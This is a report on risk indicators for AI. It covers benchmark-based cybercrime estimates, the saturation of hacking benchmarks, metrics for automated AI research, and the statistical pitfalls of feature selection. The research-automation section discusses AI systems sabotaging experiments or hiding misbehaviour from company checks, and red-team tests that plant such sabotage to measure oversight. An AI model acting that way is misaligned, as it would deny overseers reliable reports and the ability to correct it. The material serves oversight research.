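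The largest rise with 2025 systems appeared in the simplest scenario, the amateur with the fake invoices, which is also where the indicators fit worst. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines, so it used the two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, instead. The simulated experts attributed the rise to AI's ability to write personal emails and gather information about their recipients. Neither benchmark tests those skills. In this scenario, a score on them indicated little more than a model's generation, and it would mislead if a developer trained a model to be good at hacking and poor at persuasion, or the reverse.

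Murray and colleagues admit this gap and many others. They assume that criminals get unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions push the estimates up. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, and a key control indicator would enter the calculation at that step. They also tie each factor to a single test. Using both tests for every factor would require estimates for every combination of scores. With five levels on each test, each expert would have to give 250 sets of estimates instead of 50. For now, they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

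Experts' estimates can help check an indicator. If the estimates stay low from the easiest task on a benchmark to the hardest, the benchmark may be the wrong one for that factor, or its tasks may cover too narrow a range. In the ransomware study, the estimates rose more steeply from easier to harder tasks on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or the five tasks SaferAI picked from it may have differed more in difficulty.

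### Where the two tests stand now

SaferAI published its results in December 2025 and used a Cybench score of 55% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026 some models had reached the maximum score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 100% for both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, on single attempts at the 35 exercises that Anthropic runs. Other testers get somewhat lower scores with different exercises, tools and budgets. *CT0* (2026), a paper from October, reports 28 of 33 for alias3 and 27 of 33 for GPT-5.5, with three attempts at each exercise and a limit of $40. It concludes that scores on whole exercises no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

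The same paper uses a version of Cybench that still does. It splits 40 exercises into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model in the comparison scores 56.1%, which again leaves room to measure improvement. But the results are somewhat less relevant to real attacks, because real attackers can try more than once and spend more, and nobody guides them from one subtask to the next.

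BountyBench results are harder to interpret. SaferAI's figure for the best agent was 12.5% of the detection tasks. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a tool, built around language models, that found 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws, or 96%. The best earlier result its developers knew of was 20%. They counted a success whenever the tool's report matched the known flaw, so their figure and SaferAI's aren't directly comparable. Some of the models may also have seen the published flaws in training. To reduce this problem, the developers added a set of flaws made public in 2025 and 2026. With GPT-5.5, the tool found 97% of the flaws in both sets combined, while the best ordinary AI agent in the comparison found about 59%, so much of the tool's score comes from the software around the model.

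These results have two consequences for SaferAI's mapping. First, the factors that depend on Cybench now belong at the top of the scale, which the experts treated as a hypothetical future. In autumn 2025, when SaferAI used the simulated experts' estimates, it placed the best model at an exercise that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. When it used the human experts' estimates, it had to place the model at an 11-minute exercise, because those experts had rated only five tasks and the next harder one was too hard for the model. Second, today's strongest models have passed all of these levels and the mapping has no estimates for anything higher, so a model that only just solves the hardest exercises would get the same value as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

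The BountyBench factors probably belong much higher too, but nobody can say exactly where, because SaferAI's conversion requires a model's results on individual tasks and few of those are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database covers ten models but has results for only 28% of the model-task combinations.

A team could switch to newer tests. Developers already seem to have done so, judging by *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that also collects frontier models' scores. Its cybersecurity table contains neither Cybench nor BountyBench. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93 on CVE-Bench, which leaves little room to measure improvement, and at 83.6 on CyberGym. Both tests were among the 24 that SaferAI considered but did not choose. On ExploitGym, a newer test, the same model scores 25 when it has two hours and 35 when it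 has six.

Some newer tests also address the ranking problem. *ExploitBench* (2026) argues that the web flaws in tests like BountyBench are essentially all or nothing, because the attacker either gets the data or doesn't. It offers a ladder of increasingly difficult achievements against large, complex software, ending with running the attacker's own code. The attack itself determines the order of difficulty, so nobody has to guess it afterwards.

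If SaferAI replaces a test, it needs new estimates for every factor attached to the new one, because the experts made their estimates for particular tasks. One of the two indicators reached its ceiling within about four months of publication, and collecting one scenario's estimates from human experts can take nearly that long. The division into four factors and the estimates for a world without AI will last longer because they don't depend on the tests.

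### Measuring the automation of AI research

SaferAI could work backwards from a loss in dollars because cybercrime has attackers, victims and a recognisable order of events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method suits risks that build up through many small effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Automating AI research looks more like one of these gradual risks. If AI systems design, run and analyse more experiments, progress could speed up, but by different amounts for defences, safety research and dangerous capabilities.

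In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore identify what they are unsure about and look for observations that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than trying to calculate a yearly harm. One worry is that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, partly because progress in safety is harder to measure. The other concerns what they call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and providing better tools for checking.

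In March 2026 they proposed 14 metrics. The table groups most of them by the question they help answer and by how much work they take to collect.

| Question | Easier to collect | Harder to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research? | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
| Is oversight keeping up? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents of AI subverting the research; reviews of how well oversight caught past defects |
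| How much of the work has AI taken over? | Number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; capital's share of spending | How researchers spend their time |

*Capital share* is the share of research spending that goes to things like computing power rather than people. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it buys another $10 billion of computing for a larger training run, its capital share rises to 90%, even though the researchers do the same work as before.

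*Researcher time allocation* could help tell these explanations apart. If AI takes over the coding, researchers will probably spend fewer hours writing code and perhaps more checking the AI's code. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software for this. But the hours wouldn't measure how carefully anyone checked, and researchers might reasonably object to being tracked.

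*Staff surveys* ask people how much more productive AI makes them. They are cheap, and a company can compare the answers of its safety teams with those of its other teams. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and employees of an AI company may have reasons to be enthusiastic about AI. A randomised trial, which assigns tasks at random to people working with or without AI, avoids much of this problem, but it costs far more, and models may have changed by the time the results arrive.

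*AI subversion incidents* are cases in which an AI system undermines the research it is doing, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. A company can count only the incidents it notices, so a falling count may mean that the AI is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better. Another proposal, *oversight red-teaming*, would help the company estimate how many incidents it misses. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the normal checks catch it. If the checks catch 30% of the planted sabotage and the company has found six real incidents in a year, the true number would be around 20, provided that real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind.

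*Oversight effectiveness retrospectives* look back at defects in finished work. Reviewers record how serious each defect was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much people or software had checked the work. This metric takes the most effort of the oversight metrics, and it is a lagging indicator because reviewers can record a defect only after someone has found it.

Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. A company's use of AI for more high-stakes decisions may be harmless if the AI is reliable, and more frequent defects in AI-written work may be tolerable if the work is unimportant, but a rise in both at once would be a serious concern. Combining the metrics works because each has a different weakness. It would work less well if they all relied on the opinions of the company's own staff.

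They also suggest that governments could collect some metrics confidentially and publish only industry totals, while outsiders could estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development puts the February figure at under 1%. Categories such as "leads" come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it "end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The AI at least collaborates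 in more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic isn't an independent judge of its own research, and it notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those ratings overstate what an AI system contributed, the index will be too high. Changing the rating model could also move the index even if the work stayed the same.

Even an accurate share doesn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose the 26% referred to working time and people no longer spent any time on those tasks. If nothing else changed, they could finish the whole workload about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

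The share of code written by AI is a simpler indicator but less informative about research. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Earlier in 2026, Chan and colleagues cited 50% for Google. These are the companies' own counts, and an AI system that writes needlessly long code will raise the share without adding anything useful. The share also leaves out work such as choosing which experiment to run, which may take a researcher weeks and produce no code.

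OpenAI reports a wider range of measures: how productive its contributors are, how quickly they run experiments, how much they use coding agents, how often the agents succeed, and how often a person has to intervene. It breaks the last two down by the estimated length of the task. The intervention rate is the most informative measure because it can contradict the company's own account. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

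Some outside evidence also suggests caution about how much AI speeds up the work. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI brought no significant gain in efficiency on average, and it impaired their understanding of the code and their ability to read and debug it. Learning an unfamiliar library is a special case, and experienced researchers with newer models may do better. But unlike the share of code written by AI, the experiments measured what people could do.

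Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, and human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say. But the result fits what some people inside the companies report. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

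### Measures without limits

Bodkin and colleagues' main objection is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these measures would make it slow down or stop. Under the index, no one would have to act even if Claude led 50% or 90% of Anthropic's research. OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement, but it hasn't tied them to its published figures for agents' success or human intervention.

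The objection also applies to Chan and colleagues, who recommend what to track without setting limits. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call these metrics lagging proxies. That is a fair description of the defect reviews and incident counts, but not of tests of AI on research tasks, which can give warning before a company hands those tasks over to AI.

Setting a limit would be difficult even for a willing company. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete the line, the further it moves from the risk people worry about. SaferAI could check its indicators against a loss in dollars, but with research automation, nobody knows whether the danger begins when AI leads a quarter of the work or nearly all of it.

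Bodkin and colleagues instead propose basing the limit on whether people still understand the research. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people must understand the design and the behaviour of the code in depth and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

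This gives a company a definite reason to stop and avoids the question of how much automation is too much. It still needs a pass mark, which depends on the auditors' judgement, and the auditors can examine only a sample of the work. A team could also pass every audit while building something dangerous that it understands well. The audits address the worry about oversight, but a company would need other indicators to find out whether AI was advancing dangerous capabilities faster than the defences against them.

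## Why do feature-importance and elimination methods keep variables that do not matter causally?

SaferAI's researchers matched each factor in their threat models to one test. A team with enough data could let an algorithm choose indicators instead. Suppose investigators have checked 5,000 accounts and recorded which ones people misused. The team also has a hundred candidate indicators for each account, such as the number of flagged requests, total traffic, country and payment method. It fits a statistical model that predicts the investigators' verdicts from these indicators, uses software to score how much the model relies on each one, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

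Those ten will probably help predict verdicts in these records. That is a much weaker property than causing misuse, and some of the ten may not even rise when misuse rises. The usual selection methods can't test whether changing an indicator would change the amount of misuse, because they only find patterns in existing records.

### How the methods choose

The simplest method scores each indicator alone, for instance by its correlation with the verdict. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, found that this method picks variables that repeat one another and misses variables useful only in combination. The more popular methods therefore score each variable inside a model that uses many at once.

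One such model is the *random forest*, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account has more than 20 flags. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the accounts, and each question uses a variable chosen from a few drawn at random. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees.

*Impurity importance* measures how well splits on a variable separate misused accounts from harmless ones. If a share p of a group is misused, the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the group is evenly mixed. Suppose a tree takes 100 accounts, 50 of them misused, and splits them by number of flags into two groups of 50, one with 40 misused accounts and the other with 10. Impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, so the flag variable is credited with a reduction of 0.18. The software weights each reduction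 by the number of accounts in the split and adds up the variable's weighted reductions across the forest.

*Permutation importance* measures how much worse the predictions get when the software shuffles one variable among the accounts, so that each account receives some other account's value. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it as:

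importance of X = E[(Y − prediction with X shuffled)²] − E[(Y − prediction)²]

Y is the target and E is the average over accounts. When the target is a yes-or-no verdict, the share of wrong predictions replaces the squared error. If the model misclassifies 8% of accounts before the software shuffles the flags and 14% after, the importance of the flags is 6 percentage points. In a random forest, the software tests each tree on accounts that were not used to train it.

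*SHAP values* adapt the economist Lloyd Shapley's game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP divides each prediction among the variables, and analysts then average the size of each variable's share over all the accounts. The same idea can divide a model's overall accuracy. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) describes a version that adds variables to a model one at a time, records how much each one improves the fit, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose indicator A explains 30% of the variance in the target by itself, B explains 20%, and together they explain 40%. A adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if second, so its share is 25. B adds 20 or 10, so its share is 15. A hundred variables have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations, so in practice the software has to approximate the shares.

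The *lasso* fits a formula that multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses the weights that minimize:

total squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term is a penalty, and the analyst sets its strength, λ. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. The lasso sets all other weights to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the formula.

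*Recursive feature elimination*, as Guyon and colleagues describe it, involves training a model, scoring every variable, removing the one with the lowest score, and repeating these steps on the variables that remain. Analysts can use different scores. Guyon and colleagues wanted to find a few genes, out of thousands, that could distinguish types of tissue. They used a support vector machine, a model that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, and scored each gene by the square of its weight. They warned that the genes that remain longest are "not necessarily the ones that are individually most relevant", because the procedure selects a set that works well together.

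### One model and one dataset

These methods score how useful a variable is to one fitted model on one set of records. Another model, or another sample of accounts, can produce a different list of useful variables. When Guyon and colleagues used the same 38 leukemia patients to select genes by correlation and by recursive elimination, the two lists shared at most a quarter of their genes at lengths of up to 16 genes.

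Gregorutti and colleagues note that a small change in the data may completely change which variables a method keeps, especially if the variables are strongly correlated. They cite a finding that the lasso tends to keep one variable from a correlated group, more or less at random, and discard the others even if they are informative. Permutation importance can also change between runs on identical data because the software shuffles the values differently each time.

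The scores also depend on the labels. The team's model predicts what investigators decided, which may differ from what users did. If investigators were quicker to conclude that accounts with many flags were misused, part of the flags' importance comes from the investigators' habits.

### Common causes, effects and leaks

An indicator can predict misuse because both have the same cause, which statisticians call a *confounder*. For example, people planning a fraud may pay with prepaid cards to hide who they are. Their intention leads to both the choice of card and the misuse, so prepaid card use can get a high importance score. But banning the cards might do little more than make the fraudsters pay another way.

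Other indicators, such as complaints from victims, are effects of misuse and lag behind it. A more serious problem is *leakage*, which occurs when a variable contains information about the outcome that wouldn't be available when making a prediction. Suppose the records include how many hours an investigator spent on each account. These hours will predict verdicts of misuse very well, since investigators spend more time on accounts that look suspicious. The variable could top every ranking and still be useless for a new account that nobody has investigated.

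Guyon and colleagues ran into a related problem with data on the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them cancerous. When they selected genes using half of the samples, both correlation ranking and recursive elimination put a smooth-muscle gene first. The tumour samples consisted mostly of epithelial cells, which line the surfaces of organs, while the normal samples contained a lot of muscle. The gene therefore indicated what kind of tissue was in the sample. Most of the samples the models misclassified were exceptions to this pattern, such as tumours with a lot of muscle.

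With all 62 samples, the highest-ranked muscle gene fell to 41st place under recursive elimination, but only to fifth under correlation ranking. More data probably helped because it included more exceptions, which made the muscle genes less reliable than others. If every tumour sample had been low in muscle, more samples of the same kind would have made the muscle gene look better. A safety team has the same problem if all its known misuse comes from one investigation into one group, because it may choose an indicator that mainly detects that group's time zone.

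### Variables with many possible values

Some variables get high importance scores simply because they give a decision tree more ways to divide the data. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using 120 artificial observations with a yes-or-no target and five variables. One variable was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the target, so a good measure should have scored them alike. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories.

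A tree tests every way of dividing a variable's categories into two groups and uses the best one. There is one way to divide two categories, but there are seven ways to divide four, 511 to divide ten and 524,287 to divide twenty. With so many attempts, one will probably separate the accounts fairly well by luck. In the team's data, "country" would have this advantage over "has the user ever paid?", even if neither had anything to do with misuse.

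Permutation importance is less biased toward variables with many categories. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data*, a study of test-takers' behaviour, describes it as free of this bias, which is true only of its average score. Strobl and colleagues found that irrelevant variables scored close to zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied much more from run to run. A team usually does one analysis, in which an irrelevant variable with twenty categories can easily rank first.

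Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category variable informative and left the other four irrelevant. When the target was positive 45% of the time in one category and 55% in the other, standard random forest software gave the informative variable the highest permutation importance in only 19% of runs, about the same as picking one of the five at random. When the rates were 30% and 70%, it ranked that variable first in 93% of runs. The bias therefore matters most for weak indicators, which may be the only kind a safety team has. Strobl and colleagues recommend a different type of forest, which ranked the informative variable first more often in both cases (37% and 99%). *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a corrected version of impurity importance.

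### Survival by chance

A list of a hundred candidates can grow to several hundred once a team adds weekly averages, ratios and changes since last month. Suppose 200 of them have no relation to misuse. The team tests each one at the 5% level, meaning it keeps a variable if chance alone would produce an association as strong as the one observed less than 5% of the time. About 10 of the 200 will pass the test (200 × 0.05).

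If the team also has 20 informative candidates and the test detects 80% of them, 16 will pass. The final list then has 26 indicators. Ten of them, or 38%, are there by luck, and the test results don't show which ones.

Checking more accounts doesn't reduce the number of irrelevant variables that pass by chance, because a 5% significance test passes about 5% of them at any sample size. But it does shrink their correlations with the verdict. The strongest correlation among 200 irrelevant variables would typically be about 0.3 with 100 accounts, which a team might take seriously, but only about 0.04 with 5,000.

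Testing on new accounts reveals most of the variables that survived selection by chance, provided that the team sets those accounts aside before it selects any variables. Analysts often use *cross-validation*, in which they repeatedly train a model on most of the data and test it on the rest. If they first choose the variables using all the data, the test accounts have already influenced the choice. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a study of ovarian cancer detection, cites an experiment in which this mistake produced perfect classification on completely fake data.

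*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* finds this mistake in a fairly large number of publications and refers readers to an erratum by Guyon. The very high accuracies in the 2002 paper, such as 98% on colon cancer with only four genes, may therefore be too optimistic.

Even a proper test on accounts the team set aside removes only the variables that were kept by chance. Prepaid cards and the hours investigators spent on an account would both pass, because they predict the verdict just as well in those accounts, which come from the same records as the rest.

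### How copies push out a cause

A team's candidate indicators usually include several measures of the same thing, such as total flags, flags per week and the number of refused requests. Even if only one of them is causally connected to misuse, the others can get high importance scores because they correlate with it.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found two reasons why random forests favour correlated variables. First, a tree can choose from only a few randomly drawn variables at each split, so it often has a variable correlated with the cause available but not the cause itself, and then it uses the correlated variable. Second, shuffling a variable's values to measure its importance breaks its link to the other indicators as well as to the target.

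*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) shows that shuffling a variable can make it appear important because of its link with the other indicators, even if it adds no information about the target. For example, shuffling might give an account 500 refused requests when it has sent only three requests in total. The model was not trained on any such account and may misjudge it, which would make the number of refused requests appear important.

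Shapley shares have a similar weakness. Coleman notes that they can credit a variable whose weight in the full model is zero, and that two variables' shares converge as their correlation approaches 1. Coleman considers this an advantage for explanation, because a variable may affect the target through another variable. But a variable that only copies another and has no effect on the target gets the same credit.

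The cause, meanwhile, can lose most of its score. Gregorutti and colleagues calculated this for the simple case in which all the variables follow a joint bell-curve distribution and have a variance of 1. If p indicators each have a correlation of τ with the target and of c with one another, the permutation importance of each is:

2 × (τ ÷ (1 − c + pc))²

Here are the results for a strong indicator (τ = 0.7) and near-copies of it (c = 0.9):

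| Versions of the indicator | Importance of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

When the software shuffles one version, the others still supply nearly the same information, so the predictions hardly get worse. An indicator with no copies and a correlation of only 0.3 with the target scores 0.18, which is higher than the strong indicator's score once the strong one has two copies. A team that keeps only the highest scores could discard all the versions, including the cause, and lose some of its best information.

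This is consistent with the finding that forests favour correlated variables, because the resemblance between a cause and its copy raises the copy's importance and lowers the cause's. The formula describes an ideal model. Gregorutti and colleagues note that nobody had proved that real random forests follow it when variables are correlated, although their simulations fitted it well.

Recursive elimination reduces the problem because it recalculates the scores after each removal. Gregorutti and colleagues give an example with two near-copies, each with a covariance of 0.7 with the target, and four independent indicators, each with a covariance of 0.6. The formula gives each near-copy an initial importance of 0.27 and each independent indicator 0.72. If the software ranks the variables once and removes them in that order, it drops both near-copies before any independent indicator. If it recalculates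 after removing one near-copy, the other's importance rises to 0.98, the highest score.

The difference between recursive elimination and elimination from a fixed ranking can be large in real data. Gregorutti and colleagues tested both on satellite images, where a model had to identify the type of ground in the central pixel of a group of nine. It had 36 readings, four colour bands for each pixel. With five variables left, the model misclassified 13% of cases after recursive elimination and 48% using the fixed ranking. One of the central pixel's four readings reached the top ten in 54 of 100 recursive runs, but never with the fixed ranking.

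Recursive elimination doesn't always help. Gregorutti and colleagues compared it with a fixed ranking in five simulations. When the model could use only five variables, recursive elimination gave clearly lower errors in three simulations and no real gain in the other two. One of those two had little correlation between the variables, and the other was so difficult that both methods were wrong about 46% of the time. When the software set the number of variables, the two methods did about equally well in all five simulations. In an earlier comparison by Svetnik and others on one real dataset, the fixed ranking did better.

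Recursive elimination can also mislead a team looking for causes. The formula gives the cause and its copies exactly the same score, so which of them remains depends on chance variation in the data. The team keeps the information but may attribute it to the wrong variable.

### A variable that cancels noise

Correlation between two indicators lowers their importance if it is positive and raises it if it is negative. If two indicators each have a correlation of 0.3 with the target and a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the formula gives each an importance of 0.72, four times what either would have alone. An indicator uncorrelated with the target can also gain importance this way. Statisticians call such an indicator a *suppressor variable*, because it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

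Suppose the team now tracks weekly totals instead of single accounts. M is the amount of misuse in a week, which investigators have estimated for past weeks, and T is total traffic. The team measures both as differences from their averages. M has a variance of 1, T has a variance of 4, and the two are independent, so a busy week has no more misuse than a quiet one. The filter also flags some harmless requests, and more traffic means more of these false flags. In suitable units, the number of flags is:

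F = M + T

The variance of F is 1 + 4 = 5, and its covariance with M is 1. F alone therefore explains 1² ÷ (5 × 1) = 20% of the variance of M, and T alone explains none. But F − T equals M exactly, so F and T together explain 100%.

The methods that score variables together all give T a high score:

| Method | F | T |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained alone | 20% | 0% |
| Squared weight, with both variables on the same scale | 5 | 4 |
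| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Average size of SHAP value | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 60% | 40% |

The SHAP figures assume normal distributions and use the standard version for linear models, which treats the inputs as independent. The lasso also keeps T unless the penalty is more than about half the size needed to remove every variable. In a random forest, T is useless for a tree's first split but becomes useful after a split on F, because among weeks with many flags, those with little traffic had the most misuse.

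Recursive elimination may keep T and remove a real sign of misuse. Suppose the team has a third indicator, R, the number of reports from victims. R rises with misuse but also contains random noise with a variance of 3, so by itself it explains 25% of the variance of M, more than F or T does. But F − T predicts M perfectly, so R gets a weight of zero in the full model. The algorithm therefore removes R first and keeps T, even though traffic has no correlation with misuse.

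T helps because F has two causes. If F is 3 one week, there may have been a lot of misuse or just a lot of traffic, and you can tell which if you know T. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the same structure. A variable with two causes, like F, is called a *collider*. The causes can be independent overall and still become related once you know the collider's value.

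A model could put a large weight on a sensor that picks up only noise, because subtracting that noise makes another sensor's signal clearer. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses what this means for brain research. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. A surgeon who relied on that weight would look in the wrong place, even though the model's predictions would be good.

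Newer methods for explaining AI models have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular methods consistently assign importance to suppressors. When the model is linear, some of these methods, including ones that measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input, just return the model's weights. One way to spot a suppressor is to check whether the variable moves with the model's output. T has a large weight but does not move with the output.

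The example is extreme because T cancels the noise perfectly. If half of the variance in the team's traffic figures were measurement error, the weight on traffic would be only half the weight on flags, and the two together would explain a third of the variance of M instead of all of it. Traffic would still be worth including, since flags alone explain only 20%.

Whether T deserves its high score depends on what "important" means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* tentatively defines a variable as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which rules T out. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, instead count all the new information a variable adds to those already chosen, including *synergistic* information, which is available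 only from several variables together. They use an example much like this one, in which noise is independent of the target but makes a noisy signal easier to read. T is relevant by their definition.

This definition suits a team that wants the most accurate formula and expects the filter to stay the same, but it would mislead a team that wants a list of warning signs. A jump in traffic is not by itself evidence of misuse, and for a given number of flags, more traffic means less misuse.

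The formula also depends on exactly how the filter responds to traffic. Suppose an engineer improves the filter so that harmless traffic produces half as many false flags:

F = M + 0.5T

The old formula, F − T, used to give M exactly but now gives M − 0.5T, although neither misuse nor traffic has changed. Its error is 0.5T, which has a variance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. M also has a variance of 1, so the team would do equally well by guessing the average amount of misuse every week.

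A team that had used only flags would have done better. Its best estimate of M under the old filter was F ÷ 5, with an error variance of 0.8. The same estimate is more accurate under the new filter, with an error variance of 0.68. The team with the two-variable formula could predict M perfectly again by switching to F − 0.5T, but it would need new investigations to find the new coefficient. The victims' reports, which the algorithm removed first, would still explain 25% of the variance because they don't depend on the filter.

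## Must an indicator be causally connected to the harm?

The formula that combined flags with traffic can support either answer. Including traffic improved the estimate of misuse even though traffic had no causal connection to misuse, but the estimate failed as soon as an engineer changed the filter.

### The case for ignoring causes

An indicator can be useful without causing the harm it helps predict. A sailor can rely on a barometer because changes in air pressure both move the needle and bring storms, even though holding the needle still wouldn't prevent one. Most indicators in AI safety, too, don't cause what they indicate. A flag doesn't make anyone misuse a model, and a score on a hacking test doesn't give a model its skills. If teams used only indicators that cause harm, they would have to give up most of the ones they monitor.

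Statistical theory supports the sailor. The best set of variables for predicting a target is its *Markov blanket*, which consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, use lung cancer as an example. In words, their diagram contains these arrows:

- smoking → lung cancer ← genetics
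- lung cancer → coughing ← allergy
- lung cancer → fatigue

The blanket consists of smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy. Once a doctor knows all five, no other variable in the diagram adds any information about lung cancer. Only smoking and genetics are causes. Allergy is included because it can also explain a cough, which makes a cough weaker evidence of cancer in a patient with an allergy. In the misuse example, traffic likewise offered another explanation for a high number of flags.

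Any set that makes all other variables uninformative is a Markov blanket, and the smallest such set is the *Markov boundary*, though many writers use "blanket" for both.

Yu, Liu and Li argue that causal and non-causal selection methods search for the same set of variables. Non-causal methods search for "strongly relevant" variables, which carry information about the target that no combination of the others can replace, and causal methods search for the target's Markov blanket. The two sets are identical under *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only where the arrows in the diagram require it, and not because some effects happen to cancel out. The misuse example violated this assumption, because victims' reports were a direct effect of misuse but added no information about it beyond what flags and traffic provided.

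The argument concerns what the methods aim to find. In practice, many non-causal methods only approximate the Markov blanket because they examine just a few variables at a time. They do this because measuring the information shared by many variables takes a lot of data.

The word "causal" can mislead. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) calls every member of the blanket a causal feature, including the target's effects. If a team's "causal feature selection" software returns ten indicators, all ten may therefore be good predictors of the harm without any of them causing it.

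Predictors that aren't causes matter even more when nobody can measure the causes. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but they help a doctor only if the doctor doesn't know whether the patient smokes. Safety teams usually don't know the cause either, because they can't observe users' intentions.

### The case for causes

Yellow fingers can also fail as a predictor. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causality-based Feature Selection* that smokers may start hiding their habit and keep their fingers clean. A model that learned to rely on yellow fingers from old patient records will then do badly, while one that uses smoking itself will still work.

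Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a general principle. They assume that

target = g(direct causes, noise)

where the function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every setting. A prediction from all the direct causes then stays valid when something changes elsewhere in the system, a property called *invariance*. The prediction may fail if the formula leaves out one of the direct causes, or if someone interferes with the target itself.

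Suppose criminals make 1,000 AI-assisted break-in attempts a month and 10% succeed, so there are 100 incidents. The press reports half of them. One team estimates incidents from a cause, by taking 10% of attempts. Another estimates them from an effect, by doubling the number of press reports.

| What changes | Incidents | Press reports | Estimate from attempts | Estimate from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
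| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts double | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Media interest doubles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Safeguards cut the success rate to 4% | 40 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

When media interest doubles, the estimate from reports doubles although there are no more incidents than before. The estimate from attempts is still correct.

In the last row the result reverses, and the estimate from reports is correct while the estimate from attempts is wrong. New safeguards change how attempts lead to incidents, which is interference with the target itself, so the principle no longer applies to the estimate from attempts. A team that inferred harm from a model's hacking score would make the same error, because the score would stay the same after the developer added safeguards, while the harm fell.

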